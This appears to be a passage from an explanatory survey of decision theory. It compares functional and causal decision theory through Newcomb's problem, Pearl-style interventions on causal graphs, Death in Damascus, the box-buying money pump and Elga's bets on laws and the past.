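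Several readers of the gradual sequence pointed out that any rule that picks the best option will switch abruptly at some point. If one hotel slowly raises its price, you will switch to another at some exact price, and nobody finds that absurd. At that price the two hotels are equally good, so you lose nothing by switching. The same is true of a functional agent who switches to one-boxing as the predictor's reliability passes 50.05%.

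If sharing a function is all or nothing, a small change in a process can make a large difference to the value of one-boxing. Take a process whose guesses match people's choices 99% of the time. If it falls just short of computing the agent's function, one-boxing loses her $1,000. If it just qualifies, one-boxing gains her an expected $979,000. Defenders of FDT could reply that causation can change abruptly too, since cutting a single wire can stop a switch from controlling a lamp. But MacAskill's sequence of cases is gradual, with no obvious break. The better reply is that dependence comes in degrees, as it does for unreliable calculators, though defenders of FDT would still have to explain what the degrees measure.

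### Correlations that survive a change of source code

The LessWrong test mentioned earlier, which asks whether a correlation would survive a change in the agent's source code, was a response to these examples. Its author accepted MacAskill's point that a predictor could infer what someone will do by watching her behaviour, without knowing what function she computes. He thought that his own definition covered such a predictor, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares's.

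A later post on the same site argues that their definition covered her all along. It describes a predictor who has watched the agent play Newcomb's problem 100 times and who expects one-boxing only if the agent took one box in more than half of those games. The predictor has no model of the agent's decision function. But the same function produced all the earlier choices, and they caused the prediction. If the function returns two-boxing, the agent took both boxes every time, and she now gets $1,000. If it returns one-boxing, she took one box every time, and she gets $1,000,000. The two systems that compute the same function are the agent today and the agent in her earlier games. (An agent who knew that she would only ever face this predictor could do better still by taking one box in slightly more than half of her games and both boxes in the rest, for an average of nearly $1,000,500.)

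The critic added that subjunctive dependence isn't only about predictions, and that he hadn't yet found an important case that met the new definition but not the old one. The test's author conceded that he had probably been attacking something closer to MacAskill's version. But he thought his own definition was clearer for an agent who can change her strategy between games, since she shouldn't assume that her record settles what she does next. The critic answered that if the history of play is one of her observations, each game gives her function a new input, and neither definition implies full dependence.

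The critic seems to have the stronger argument. The test does usefully replace a puzzle about sameness with an experiment one could run, at least on a machine, by installing different code and checking whether the predictions still match the behaviour. But it gives the wrong answer about a twin who independently came to reason exactly as the agent does. Rewriting the agent's code would leave the twin unchanged, so the two would no longer match. Taken literally, the test therefore counts their choices as independent, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares count them as dependent. It is a good test of whether a predictor is tracking an agent, but not a general account of what it is to share a function.

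### Pragmatic FDT

In July 2026, a few days after Bentham's Bulldog published his attack, an academic decision theorist proposed a variant called pragmatic FDT, which does without any general account of when two algorithms are the same. The agent looks for matches between her own decision process and other parts of the world, and acts on one only if it looks real and she can gain from it. She proceeds in four steps:

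1. She works out what a causal agent would do and how much utility to expect from it. This is her baseline.
2. She searches for likely matches between her decision process and other processes.
3. For each match, she finds the best way of responding to her inputs, on the assumption that the other process will respond correspondingly. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and supposes that otherwise the world will behave as it does in the baseline.
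4. If the best of these results beats the baseline, she acts on that match. If none does, she does what a causal agent would do.

A match is a relabelling, φ, that turns the inputs and outputs of one function into those of the other. If f is the agent's function and g is the other one, then g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x)) for every relevant input x, which means that relabelling the input and then applying g gives the same result as applying f and then relabelling the output. With MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the sums unchanged and reverses the sign of the answers. Given 2 + 2, the ordinary calculator shows 4, which φ relabels as −4, the answer the foreign calculator shows.

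The relabelling may cover only part of what the two systems do. Two thermostats from rival firms may share no circuitry and still both switch on the heating below a set temperature. Two negotiators may match only in how they respond to a low offer. To find such matches, the agent uses the methods people already use to tell whether two programs do the same job. She can read the code, or run both programs on many inputs and look for one on which they disagree. If someone claims to be a predictor, she can run randomised trials to check whether the predictions follow people's decisions or only something that usually goes with them.

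Suppose an agent following functional decision theory faces Newcomb's problem. She gives a 1% chance to the predictor's running a perfect copy of her, and thinks that otherwise box B is as likely to be full as empty whatever she does. Taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,000 + 0.99 × $501,000, which is $496,000. Taking only box B is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $500,000, which is $505,000, so even a 1% chance of a perfect copy is enough for her to take one box.

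The fourth step needs a repair. Suppose she is certain that the predictor runs a perfect copy of her and that she will take one box. She is then certain that box B is full. The causal baseline for taking both boxes is $1,001,000, which beats the $1,000,000 for taking one, so under the rule as written she should take both. This is clearly not the intended result. She should also assume that the match holds when she evaluates two-boxing, which is then worth only $1,000.

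The proposal's author accepts MacAskill's claim that the advice changes as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, and adds that it changes more than once.

| How the predictor makes her guess | What pragmatic FDT recommends |
|---|---|
| She checks for a gene that goes with two-boxing 99.9% of the time | Take both boxes |
| She goes by nationality | Take both boxes |
| She is a shrewd person with a good instinct for people | Usually take both boxes |
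| She simulates the agent | Take one box |
| She simulates an agent who can tell whether she is in the simulation | Take one box if simulated and both if real |

Nobody has seen a person's genes change with her decision, so there is no match to use in the first case. Nationality is similar. Scots who keep taking one box overestimate the predictor's insight, and would do better to take both boxes while she still expects them to take one. An English agent could fake a Scottish accent, but that would only work against a predictor who judges nationality by accent.

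The advice about the shrewd person is harder to accept. According to the proposal, the agent would like to convey that she will take one box if the other person is perceptive enough to see this, and both if not. On this account, that is hard to convey, so she will usually take both and the other person will usually foresee it. But with the standard prizes, a 1% chance that the other person's guess would follow her decision was enough to favour one-boxing. If the shrewd person responds even slightly to how the agent decides, the third step seems to recommend taking one box.

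Pragmatic FDT handles the foreign calculator well, since the agent can use a match without asking whether the two algorithms are really the same. In practice, she can also ignore the possibility of a match between the US economy and a person's decisions until somebody proposes one she could use. The proposal's author accepts that different agents will find different matches and may rightly make different choices. Because the agent weights each match by its probability, her estimates of her options' value needn't change sharply when a predictor becomes slightly more sophisticated.

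But she can't assign a probability to a match without some idea of what would make the match real. Past agreement isn't enough, since the gene agrees with people's choices 99.9% of the time. The other process must be one whose response would have matched her decision whichever way she had decided. The proposal aims to avoid hypotheticals about functions giving outputs that they don't give, and its methods for finding matches do need only ordinary evidence. Yet its third step still requires the agent to suppose that her own function responds in various ways and that the other process responds accordingly, although each will in fact respond in only one way.

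## How does a functional agent work out what would happen if she chose otherwise?

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, when a functional agent imagines her decision function returning some option, she must change everything that subjunctively depends on its output and nothing else. Soares and Levinstein apply the same requirement to copies, so two systems that implement the same function must give the same result in her hypotheticals as well as in fact.

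By this standard, a causal agent changes too little in Newcomb's problem, because she holds the prediction fixed when she imagines choosing otherwise. An evidential agent changes too much, as a case from Yudkowsky and Soares shows. An agent can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her take the bill she would otherwise have left, and she then needs a hospital check-up that costs $1,000. Suppose an evidential agent believes that she almost always takes the $1. She concludes that if she took the $100, a ray would almost certainly have hit her, and she would lose $900 overall. So she takes the $1, which confirms her belief about herself. Causal and functional agents take the $100, because neither imagines that her choice affects whether a ray struck.

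*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) ranks the theories by how much of the world their agents change when they imagine making a choice. Evidential agents change a great deal, causal agents change as little as possible, and functional agents fall in between. Yudkowsky and Soares use a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to specify exactly where.

### Intervening on a graph

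Pearl represents a situation as a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly influences the second. The LessWrong post *Decision theory* uses the example of a beach. The season influences whether it is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week together influence how many people come. Suppose last Wednesday was cloudy and you want to know how many people would have come if it had been sunny. You intervene on the weather:

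1. Set the weather to "sunny" and delete the arrow that runs into it from the season.
2. Follow the arrows that lead out of the weather and recompute whatever they reach. In this case that is only the number of people on the beach, which you work out from the usual figures for a sunny Wednesday.
3. Leave everything else as it was. The day is still Wednesday, and each season is as probable as before.

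Pearl writes this as do(WEATHER = sunny). Deleting the arrow distinguishes an intervention from a piece of news. If you learned that last Wednesday had been sunny, you would think it a little more likely that the season was summer, but merely supposing that it had been sunny gives you no reason to change your mind about the season.

Interventions also work when an agent is already certain what she will do, a case where evidential reasoning fails. Calculating the conditional probability P(o | a) involves dividing by the probability of a. If an evidential agent is certain she will take one box, two-boxing has probability zero, so she can't evaluate it. She will take one box simply because she was sure she would, and she would have taken both if she had been sure of that instead. An intervention replaces the variable's old value, however probable that value was, so an agent who uses interventions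 can evaluate options she is certain she won't take.

### The two rules

A causal agent takes the action a that gives the highest value of

E(V | do(ACT = a))

and a functional agent takes the action a that gives the highest value of

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

E is an expected value, an average weighted by probability. V is how much the agent values the outcome, and ACT is the variable for what her body does. P is her probability distribution over all the variables in her model, G is the graph of arrows between them, and x is what she has observed. FDT(P, G, x) is the variable for the output of functional decision theory on inputs P, G and x. The causal agent also uses a distribution and a graph, although they don't appear in her formula. She needs the graph to know which variables an intervention affects.

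The rules differ mainly in that a causal agent intervenes on a physical fact and a functional agent on a mathematical one. The functional agent's model therefore needs variables for the outputs of functions. It might include one for 6288 + 1048, with nearly all of its probability on 7336 and arrows running to the displays of two calculators. Before she compares her actions, a causal agent also updates her probabilities on what she has seen, whereas a functional agent puts what she has seen into x. If the functional agent had seen something else, she would be intervening on a different variable. This second difference doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, where she sees nothing informative before she chooses, so x can be left out below.

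Causal, evidential and functional decision theory recommend the same action in most everyday decisions. They agree whenever everything correlated with an agent's action is an effect of that action. Topper gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner on a grid, whose decision to move right is correlated only with where it ends up.

### Newcomb's problem as two graphs

In the causal agent's graph, arrows run from her predisposition to her action and to the prediction. The prediction also depends on whether the predictor is right this time, which has a probability of 99%. Another arrow runs from the prediction to the contents of box B. Her action and the contents of box B together determine her winnings.

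When she intervenes on her action, she deletes the arrow from her predisposition. The only arrow leading out of her action goes to her winnings, so she recomputes those and nothing else. If p is the probability that box B is full, it is the same in both of her hypotheticals:

- One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0, which is $1,000,000p.
- Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $1,000,000p + $1,000.

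Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p. If she knows that she reasons this way and that the predictor knows it too, she will put p at about 1%, which makes one-boxing worth $10,000 and two-boxing worth $11,000.

The functional agent's graph has the same shape, but the variable FDT(P, G) takes the place of her predisposition. Arrows run from it to her action and to the prediction, and she intervenes on it instead of on her action. She therefore has two arrows to follow. Along one of them her action changes, and along the other the prediction changes, and with it the contents of the box:

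- One-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0, which is $990,000.
- Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, which is $11,000.

(Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 as the value of one-boxing for an evidential agent. Her sum is the same as this one, so it should be $990,000, the figure they give for the functional agent.)

The causal agent's graph already contains a predisposition that influences both her action and the prediction, so why doesn't she intervene on that? *Decision theory* describes an agent who intervenes on something similar, her "innards", meaning the physical circuits between her senses and her actions. She takes one box because the predictor scanned those circuits. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) likewise finds that an agent who intervenes on her decision rule will take one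 box, even when every arrow in her graph stands for ordinary physical causation. A causal theorist will object that the scan is over, so changing her circuits now would not change what the predictor saw.

The twin's dilemma shows why functional theorists need a mathematical variable and not just an earlier physical one. Suppose the agent and her twin are programs with the same source code. If she imagines a physical change to her own circuits, or to the decision rule that her own copy of the code produced, her twin's choice stays the same, so she defects. MacDermott and colleagues point out that she can instead imagine the code producing a different rule wherever it runs. Her twin's rule then changes along with hers, and she cooperates.

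A functional agent's choice depends on where the arrows in her graph go. In the smoking lesion problem, she smokes because her graph has no arrow from her decision function to the cancer. But her decision rule doesn't specify where to draw the arrows. Given a graph with such an arrow, she could apply the same rule and decide not to smoke.

### How good must the predictor be?

Let r be the probability that box B is full if the function returns one-boxing, and s the probability that it is full if the function returns two-boxing. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000r and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000s + $1,000. A functional agent therefore takes one box when r − s is greater than 0.001, that is, when one-boxing raises the chance that box B is full by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

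If the predictor is right with probability q whichever way the agent decides, then r − s is 2q − 1, which gives the threshold of 50.05% mentioned earlier. The threshold depends on the prizes. If box A held $100,000 instead of $1,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 55% of the time, and if it held $900,000, more than 95%.

The 99% in the sums above has to be the predictor's accuracy in each of the agent's hypotheticals. A good overall record doesn't guarantee this, because the predictor who goes by eye colour can have one too, even though r and s are equal for that predictor.

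### A variable for her own answer

An agent's model can include a variable for the decision she is still making, just as you can have a variable for 6288 + 1048 before you do the sum, and spread your probability over several answers. As Topper explains, the agent can ask what would follow from an output that her function doesn't in fact give, because she doesn't yet know which one it gives.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the variable from the decision itself. The variable is part of the agent's model, and she sets it to each option in turn. The decision is what she arrives at once she has compared the results. It does no harm if she is nearly sure of it from the start, because an intervention overrides whatever value she expected. (An agent who can prove what she will decide faces further difficulties.)

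The variable's name raises a puzzle of its own. It refers to the agent's whole model, P and G, yet it is also a part of that model. If the model had to include a complete copy of itself, that copy would have to include another, and so on for ever. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem that provides a way out, using a trick that programmers call quining. A program can print its own full text without storing a copy of it. Consider this instruction:

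Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction will write out the instruction itself. A model can refer to itself in the same way, by including instructions for writing out its own description.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the agent can't avoid this problem by asking what would happen if she used a different decision function. She might go through a list of other functions, work out how well she would do with each, and copy the best one. But the predictor studied the function she really has, so if she imagines acting like another function, she must also imagine that the predictor's model of her real function behaved like that other one. She is then imagining her real function giving an output that it doesn't give, which is what she was trying to avoid.

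### The missing "true" operator

Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked a rule that needed no graph. It would have the agent maximise

E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a)).

The "true" operator takes a statement of logic or mathematics and changes the agent's probabilities to what they should be if that statement were true. For example, one could suppose that the twin prime conjecture is false and find how likely the Riemann hypothesis would then be. Both are unsolved problems about prime numbers. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and the Riemann hypothesis concerns how the primes are distributed. One could also suppose that an agent's decision function returns two-boxing, and find how likely the box would then be to be full.

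Nobody knows how to define this operator. Ordinary conditional probability doesn't work because all but one of the agent's suppositions about her own output are mathematically false, and there is no accepted account of probabilities conditional on a mathematical falsehood. Some functional theorists hope that research on counterpossibles will eventually supply one.

In the meantime, Yudkowsky and Soares assume the agent is given a graph in advance, with arrows that show how a change in one mathematical variable would affect everything else. Pearl's method of intervention then works as before. To work out what would happen if her function returned two-boxing, the agent changes one variable and follows the arrows. She doesn't have to derive anything from the supposition, and whether it makes sense is a separate question.

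A causal agent also gets her graph in advance. But for functional decision theory, drawing the graph requires answering most of the hard questions, such as whether each of the shrewd judge of character, the predictor who goes by nationality and the near-copy with slightly different code depends on the agent's decision function. The formula derives a recommendation from those answers but doesn't help anyone find them.

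### Where the arrows would come from

Pearl gave an account of how to work out what causes what from observation and experiment. MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that a causal agent could use, at least in principle. She finds people like herself who face the same problem, tells each of them at random what to do, and records how much they get. Her instructions must come from outside the problem, so that no predictor could have foreseen them. In Newcomb's problem, she would find box B full about equally often for people told to take both boxes and people told to take only box B, and the two-boxers would get $1,000 more on average. She could also randomly assign people decision rules before the predictor examines them, and compare the results.

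MacDermott and colleagues say that functional decision theory has an "epistemic problem", because nobody can say, even in principle, how a functional agent would find out what would happen if she chose otherwise. Installing different code in a machine wouldn't tell her, because the machine would then compute a different function, which isn't the same as the old function giving a different output. If two machines run copies of one program, an experimenter could alter the program before copying it and see both machines change, but this would only show that both depend on the original program, which is an ordinary physical cause. It wouldn't help with a twin who independently came to reason like the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the task of learning these dependencies from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory.

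Some of the difficulty arises before any experiment. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) points out that a really accurate model of the world would be made up of molecules, not algorithms. Somebody has to work out which molecules are running the agent's algorithm, even if another system runs it in a different programming language or in deliberately obscure code. Causal agents have a milder version of this problem. Many transistors or neurons together produce an action, and a graph that represents it by a single variable may leave out important effects, such as the agent overheating during a long calculation.

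Finding all the exact copies wouldn't be enough either. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite 20% of the time. Each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. The right graph has two arrows into the opponent's action, one from the agent's algorithm and one from a random variable. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × $2, or $1.60, and defecting is worth 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $3, or $1.40, so she should cooperate. This graph is easy to draw because we are told how the opponent behaves. The right graph is much harder to work out when an algorithm is correlated with the agent's without referring to it, or when an opponent relies on an imperfect model of her.

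*Operationalizing FDT*, a more recent post, proposes deriving the arrows from patterns in an agent's beliefs about mathematics. With the two calculators, for example, seeing one display helps you predict the other only if you don't already know the sum, which suggests a graph in which the sum influences both. But an agent who already knows the relevant facts can't see such a pattern. She would have to forget them or go back to her earlier beliefs. The post suggests that she might use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them over time, and look at the probabilities it assigned before it became confident of the answer. It also suggests treating two facts as connected if an argument for one makes it easier to write an argument for the other, which would work even for facts she already knows.

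Such patterns don't always settle which way the arrows point. The calculators' displays would show the same pattern if the Paris display influenced the sum and the sum influenced the Tokyo display. On that graph, tampering with the machine in Paris would change what 6288 and 1048 add up to. The post acknowledges that different graphs can fit the same pattern, but argues that a realistic graph has so many variables that some further pattern will probably rule out the wrong ones. That is plausible for a calculator, which has many other parts to examine. It is less clear what further evidence would settle the direction of the arrow between an agent's decision function and somebody's rough impression of her. The post's own procedure also still relies on intuition at one step.

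MacDermott and colleagues suggest doing without the mathematical arrows. An agent could ask how well people with each decision rule tend to do, and adopt the rule that would be the best news. She would need only observed correlations to do this, and she would take one box and cooperate with her twin. They think this is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, because it seems to give different advice only in cases that philosophers already regard as doubtful, such as the smoking lesion. If a functional theorist accepted the substitute because she agrees that the smoking lesion is a confused problem, she would give up the requirement that only what depends on her decision should change in her hypotheticals. She would then again need some other reason to ignore a gene that is merely correlated with a decision rule.

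## Why is it easy to imagine one-boxing and finding the box empty?

A causal agent doesn't need variables for mathematical functions to say what would have happened if he had chosen otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine meeting such an agent, Carl, as he walks away with $1,000 after facing a perfect predictor. They ask him what would have happened if he had taken only box B. He replies, "Then I would have left empty-handed," and says he is glad he took both boxes.

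Someone who took both boxes and found box B empty can easily imagine having taken only box B. They only have to change one movement of their arm. The predictor has still come and gone, box B is still empty, and the $1,000 stays on the table. This scene contains no contradiction, and an artist could draw it without anything looking wrong.

The scene leaves out why Carl would have left the $1,000 behind. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who favours causal decision theory, raises a similar worry in his blog post *Why would you do that?* Suppose someone stays away from a cliff edge because she is afraid of heights. If we imagine she went to the edge because she wasn't afraid, going may look better than staying away, and the theory would then wrongly tell her to go. If we imagine she went while still terrified, because of a glitch in her brain, she would presumably turn round at once and seek medical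 advice. Neither case seems to be the one she has in mind when she asks how good it would be to go.

The same question arises about Carl. A good predictor would probably have foreseen his choice if he came to think that one-boxing was best, but might not have if his arm slipped. It is easy to imagine him one-boxing and finding the box empty partly because we don't have to specify why he took only one box.

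### Rare mistakes and impossible ones

When the predictor is right 99% of the time, some people do take one box and find it empty. The problem as stated allows for such mistakes, so one can imagine them without supposing that the prediction was unrelated to how the agent decides. A functional agent also allows for them, but gives them a weight of only 1%. Carl has seen that his own box was empty, and he treats it as certain that he would still have found it empty if he had taken only that box.

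A perfect predictor never makes such a mistake, so the problem rules out Carl's scene. Yet his picture is exactly the same as before. A predictor's accuracy is a matter of how she does over many games, or of how she makes her guesses, and a picture of one man with one empty box shows neither. So being able to picture the scene is no evidence that it could happen in the game.

But "perfect" can mean that the predictor is always right in fact, or that she would be right whatever the agent did. Carl's answer contradicts only the second, stronger claim.

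### Dominance and the calculator that shows 3159

Causal theorists base their case on the dominance argument rather than on a mental picture. The agent's choice has no causal influence on whether the million is in box B, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether it is there or not. The lack of causal influence distinguishes this argument from the student's argument for not studying.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the arithmetic but object to the comparison. Getting from $1,000,000 to $1,001,000 requires changing the agent's action while keeping the prediction fixed. The prediction came from an accurate model of her decision function, so on their view this means changing her action while the function still returns one-boxing. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator adding 6288 and 1048 displays 3159, even though the sum is still 7336.

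We can picture a calculator displaying 3159, but it would be broken. We can also picture an agent who decides to take one box and whose hand then takes both. A deliberating agent, though, wants to know what would happen if she decided to take both boxes, not what would happen if her hand didn't carry out her decision.

Carl could reply that he imagines his decision changing along with his arm, and only the predictor's model of him staying the same. But that is like imagining two working calculators giving different answers to the same sum, and it is no easier to reconcile with a perfect predictor.

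Yudkowsky and Soares add that every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own version of dominance. If an agent compares her options by what each is evidence for, refusing to smoke "dominates" smoking in the smoking lesion problem. If she holds fixed that the prediction nearly always matches her decision, switching from one box to two makes her worse off. They conclude that dominance can't decide between the theories, and prefer to compare how much utility each theory's followers tend to get. This shows that the dominance argument depends on causal hypotheticals, so it can't independently support them. A causal theorist can still say that holding fixed what you can't influence is a natural way to choose, rather than just one convention among several.

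### Would a predictor who is never wrong have been wrong?

Causal theorists can say that a perfect predictor would have been wrong about Carl if he had chosen otherwise. Similarly, someone who has never missed her train would have missed it yesterday if she had left home ten minutes later. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, accept this even of a predictor they call infallible, meaning one that in fact always predicts correctly.

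David Lewis traced the dispute to two kinds of conditional. One-boxers are moved by "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire", which is about what to expect, while two-boxers are moved by "if I took only one box, I would be $1,000 poorer", which is about what difference the choice makes. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, published as Stalnaker (1980), Robert Stalnaker similarly argued that someone who has taken both boxes should bet against getting the million, whereas if she had taken one, she should have bet on getting it. But he said this gives her no reason for regret, because choosing differently would have changed "only the fair betting odds, not the facts".

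All of this assumes that the past stays fixed when we imagine a different choice, but in ordinary English it doesn't always. *Two-boxing is irrational*, a paper that argues for taking one box, borrows an example from the philosopher Kent Bach. A man who insists on eight hours' sleep went to bed at midnight and got up at 8. He can truthfully say that if he had got up at 6, he would have gone to bed at 10. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual, because it changes an earlier event to fit a later one. *Two-boxing is irrational* concedes that causal theorists are free to stipulate a reading that doesn't backtrack. They have a good reason to do so, since getting up earlier can't cause someone to have gone to bed earlier.

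Dorst (2013) argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that Carl's claim is false even so. An agent can hardly be confident that the predictor is right this time if he thinks she is often wrong in similar possible situations. So we should take her to be right in nearly all the possible worlds close to ours. Then in the closest world where Carl takes one box, she predicted it and filled the box, so he should take one box according to a theory based on counterfactuals.

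Dorst doesn't think the choice would cause the prediction. Suppose today is your only chance to visit the zoo. If you go, then a year ago you were a year away from your visit, and if you stay at home, you weren't. That fact about last year depends on your choice today, even though your choice has no effect on last year.

Whether Dorst is right about Newcomb's problem depends on which one-boxing world counts as closest. On a view associated with Lewis, the closest one matches the actual past until just before the choice, then departs slightly from the laws of nature. By then the predictor has already left the box empty, and she could not have predicted the departure from anything she observed. She could be right in almost every other nearby world and still be wrong in this one. So Carl's answer can be true, but only because the measure of closeness holds the prediction fixed. His answer doesn't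 give him a further reason to hold the prediction fixed when he chooses.

*Two-boxing is irrational* accepts Carl's counterfactual but denies that it can justify his choice. The paper holds that an aim about what would have happened can justify an action only if it leads to a plain aim, one that doesn't refer to what would have happened. In the paper's example, a businessman wants only to make more than his rival would have made in his place. He believes that the rival would have made $1 million, so he has the plain aim of making more than $1 million, which gives him a reason to prefer a deal worth $2 million to one worth $900,000. Someone who has decided on two boxes believes that box B is empty, so his aim of getting more than he would with one box becomes the aim of getting more than nothing. But all his evidence still indicates that he will get more than nothing if he takes one box, so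 this aim gives him no reason to prefer two.

A functional theorist should hesitate to use this argument. In the gum case, chewing is a bad sign, so the plain aim of surviving seems to favour not chewing. The chewer can then aim only to be safer than she would be if she didn't chew. If that kind of aim can't justify taking both boxes, it's hard to see how it could justify chewing, which functional theorists recommend.

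### Death in Damascus

Ahmed's case of Death and the random coin builds on an older one from Gibbard and Harper. They retell a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, but finds that Death had planned to meet him there.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death predicts perfectly, surviving is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. A functional agent expects to meet Death wherever she goes, so she stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000. Carl can't settle on a plan, because whichever city he plans to be in, he believes that Death will be there and imagines surviving in the other.

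In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco works through a simpler case in which surviving is worth 10 in either city and travel is free. If there is a 60% chance that Death's appointment book lists Damascus, going to Damascus is worth 4 and going to Aleppo is worth 6. But as the agent sets out for Aleppo, he becomes surer that the book lists Aleppo, so the value of going there falls towards 0 and the value of going to Damascus rises towards 10.

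James Joyce, a leading causal theorist, proposes that the agent settle on beliefs that make both cities equally attractive. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, this happens when Carl thinks he is 50.05% likely to stay, because each city then seems to him to be worth $499,500. The truly random coin is also worth $499,500 to him, since it would give him an even chance of surviving and an even chance of paying for the journey, so he won't pay $1 for it.

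As with the empty box, Carl imagines a perfect predictor failing just when he makes his present choice. But dominance doesn't support him here, because staying in Damascus would be better than using the coin if Death were in Aleppo and worse if Death were in Damascus. This makes the case harder for a causal theorist to accept than Newcomb's problem.

In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon defends causal decision theory in a similar unstable case where the agent can also play safe. Solomon argues that an agent who dislikes risk has a reason to play safe. It's less clear that this would persuade Carl to buy the coin, because he thinks he has about an even chance of surviving in either city, and the coin gives him an even chance too. Solomon also accepts that dislike of risk can't explain all of the theory's problems.

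### Paying for boxes that are probably empty

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers an agent two boxes at $1 each. The agent may buy one or neither. A predictor who is right 75% of the time has put $3 in each box that the predictor expected the agent not to buy. An agent who follows causal decision theory buys a box and loses money on average, although she could lose nothing by buying neither.

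The predictor expects the agent to buy at most one box, so at least one of them contains $3. A causal agent must therefore give at least one box at least a 50% chance of holding the money, which makes it worth at least $1.50 to her, so she buys it for $1. But three times out of four, the predictor has foreseen her choice and left that box empty. The box she buys therefore contains 75 cents on average, and she loses an average of 25 cents. A functional agent takes this into account and buys neither box.

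Deliberating longer doesn't help the causal agent. If she leans towards one box, the other looks better. If she leans towards buying neither, she concludes that both probably contain $3, and buying looks better still. She can point out that at least one box is a bargain, but she knows that it usually isn't the one she picks. She also can't easily complain that the game rewards irrationality, because anyone can leave with all the money they came with.

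In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz discusses a second scenario, in which the agent can pay 20 cents beforehand to avoid being offered the boxes. If she foresees that she will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, paying the 20 cents looks sensible. Yet she would have lost nothing by keeping the 20 cents and then declining the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a diachronic Dutch book, a series of choices over time that together guarantee a loss. Similarly, a gambler who knows he is weak-willed might pay someone to keep him out of a casino, but the causal agent is protecting herself from a purchase that is rational according to her own theory.

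### The past or the laws

In a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the state of the world at any one time together determine everything that happens afterwards. If Carl's arm had moved differently, either the laws or the distant past would have had to be different. This is a problem for ordinary counterfactuals too, but Carl's answer depends on which of the two is held fixed. If the past stays the same, the box is still empty, and something happens that the actual laws forbid. If the laws stay the same, a different choice requires a different earlier state of the world. A predictor who worked out his choice from the laws and a complete description of that state would have predicted that he would take one box, so the box would be full.

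*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) develops the difficulty using two bets. In both, you must either raise your hand or keep it down, and you think some deterministic theory of physics is probably true. In the bet on the laws, you win if you raise your hand and the theory is true, or if you keep it down and the theory is false. It seems obvious that you should raise your hand.

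In the bet on the past, H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with the theory, implies that you will raise your hand now. You get a large prize if H is true and a small bonus for keeping your hand down. You can't influence what happened in 1900, so the argument for two-boxing implies that you should keep your hand down.

Elga proves that no theory can recommend both choices if it ranks options by their expected value on the supposition that you take them, using the same rule for making suppositions in both bets. Causal and evidential theories usually have this form. The proof can be put as follows:

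1. You raise your hand in the bet on the laws only if P(theory true, if you raise it) is greater than P(theory false, if you keep it down).
2. You keep your hand down in the bet on the past, however large the prize, only if P(H, if you raise it) is no greater than P(H, if you keep it down).
3. If you raise your hand and the theory is true, H must be true. So P(theory true, if you raise it) is no greater than P(H, if you raise it).
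4. If you keep your hand down and H is true, the theory must be false. So P(H, if you keep it down) is no greater than P(theory false, if you keep it down).

Steps 2 to 4 together imply that P(theory true, if you raise it) is no greater than P(theory false, if you keep it down), which contradicts step 1.

A causal theorist has to give something up. If laws merely summarise what happens, she might say that you have some influence over what the laws are, so you needn't bet on the theory. Or she might hold the laws fixed, let the past vary with your choice, and raise your hand in the bet on the past. Joyce has argued that a bet very like the one on the past isn't a genuine Newcomb problem, so the dominance argument doesn't apply to it. Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson propose leaving out combinations of acts and circumstances that the laws rule out. Solomon, in *Causal Decision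 Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that a theory of this kind can still recommend two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem.

Fusco tries to keep both choices. The proof assumes that you evaluate the two bets with the same probabilities, but the Damascus case shows that a causal agent's probabilities can change while she deliberates. In Fusco's example, set in New Jersey, a predictor has left you $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go there. You start out 75% confident that you will stay. Staying is then worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75, so you lean towards staying and become surer that the money is in Hoboken. In a separate problem, a second predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay, and has left $5 in Secaucus whatever she expected. Going earns you $5 more in either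 case, so you become surer that you will go. You start both problems with the same beliefs, but your beliefs when you act differ between them.

Fusco treats the laws of nature as a predictor of the same kind. While considering the bet on the laws, you can become confident that you will raise your hand, and while considering the bet on the past, you can become confident that you won't. If you face both bets at once, you have a new decision problem with the prizes added together, and keeping your hand down needn't be better in every case.

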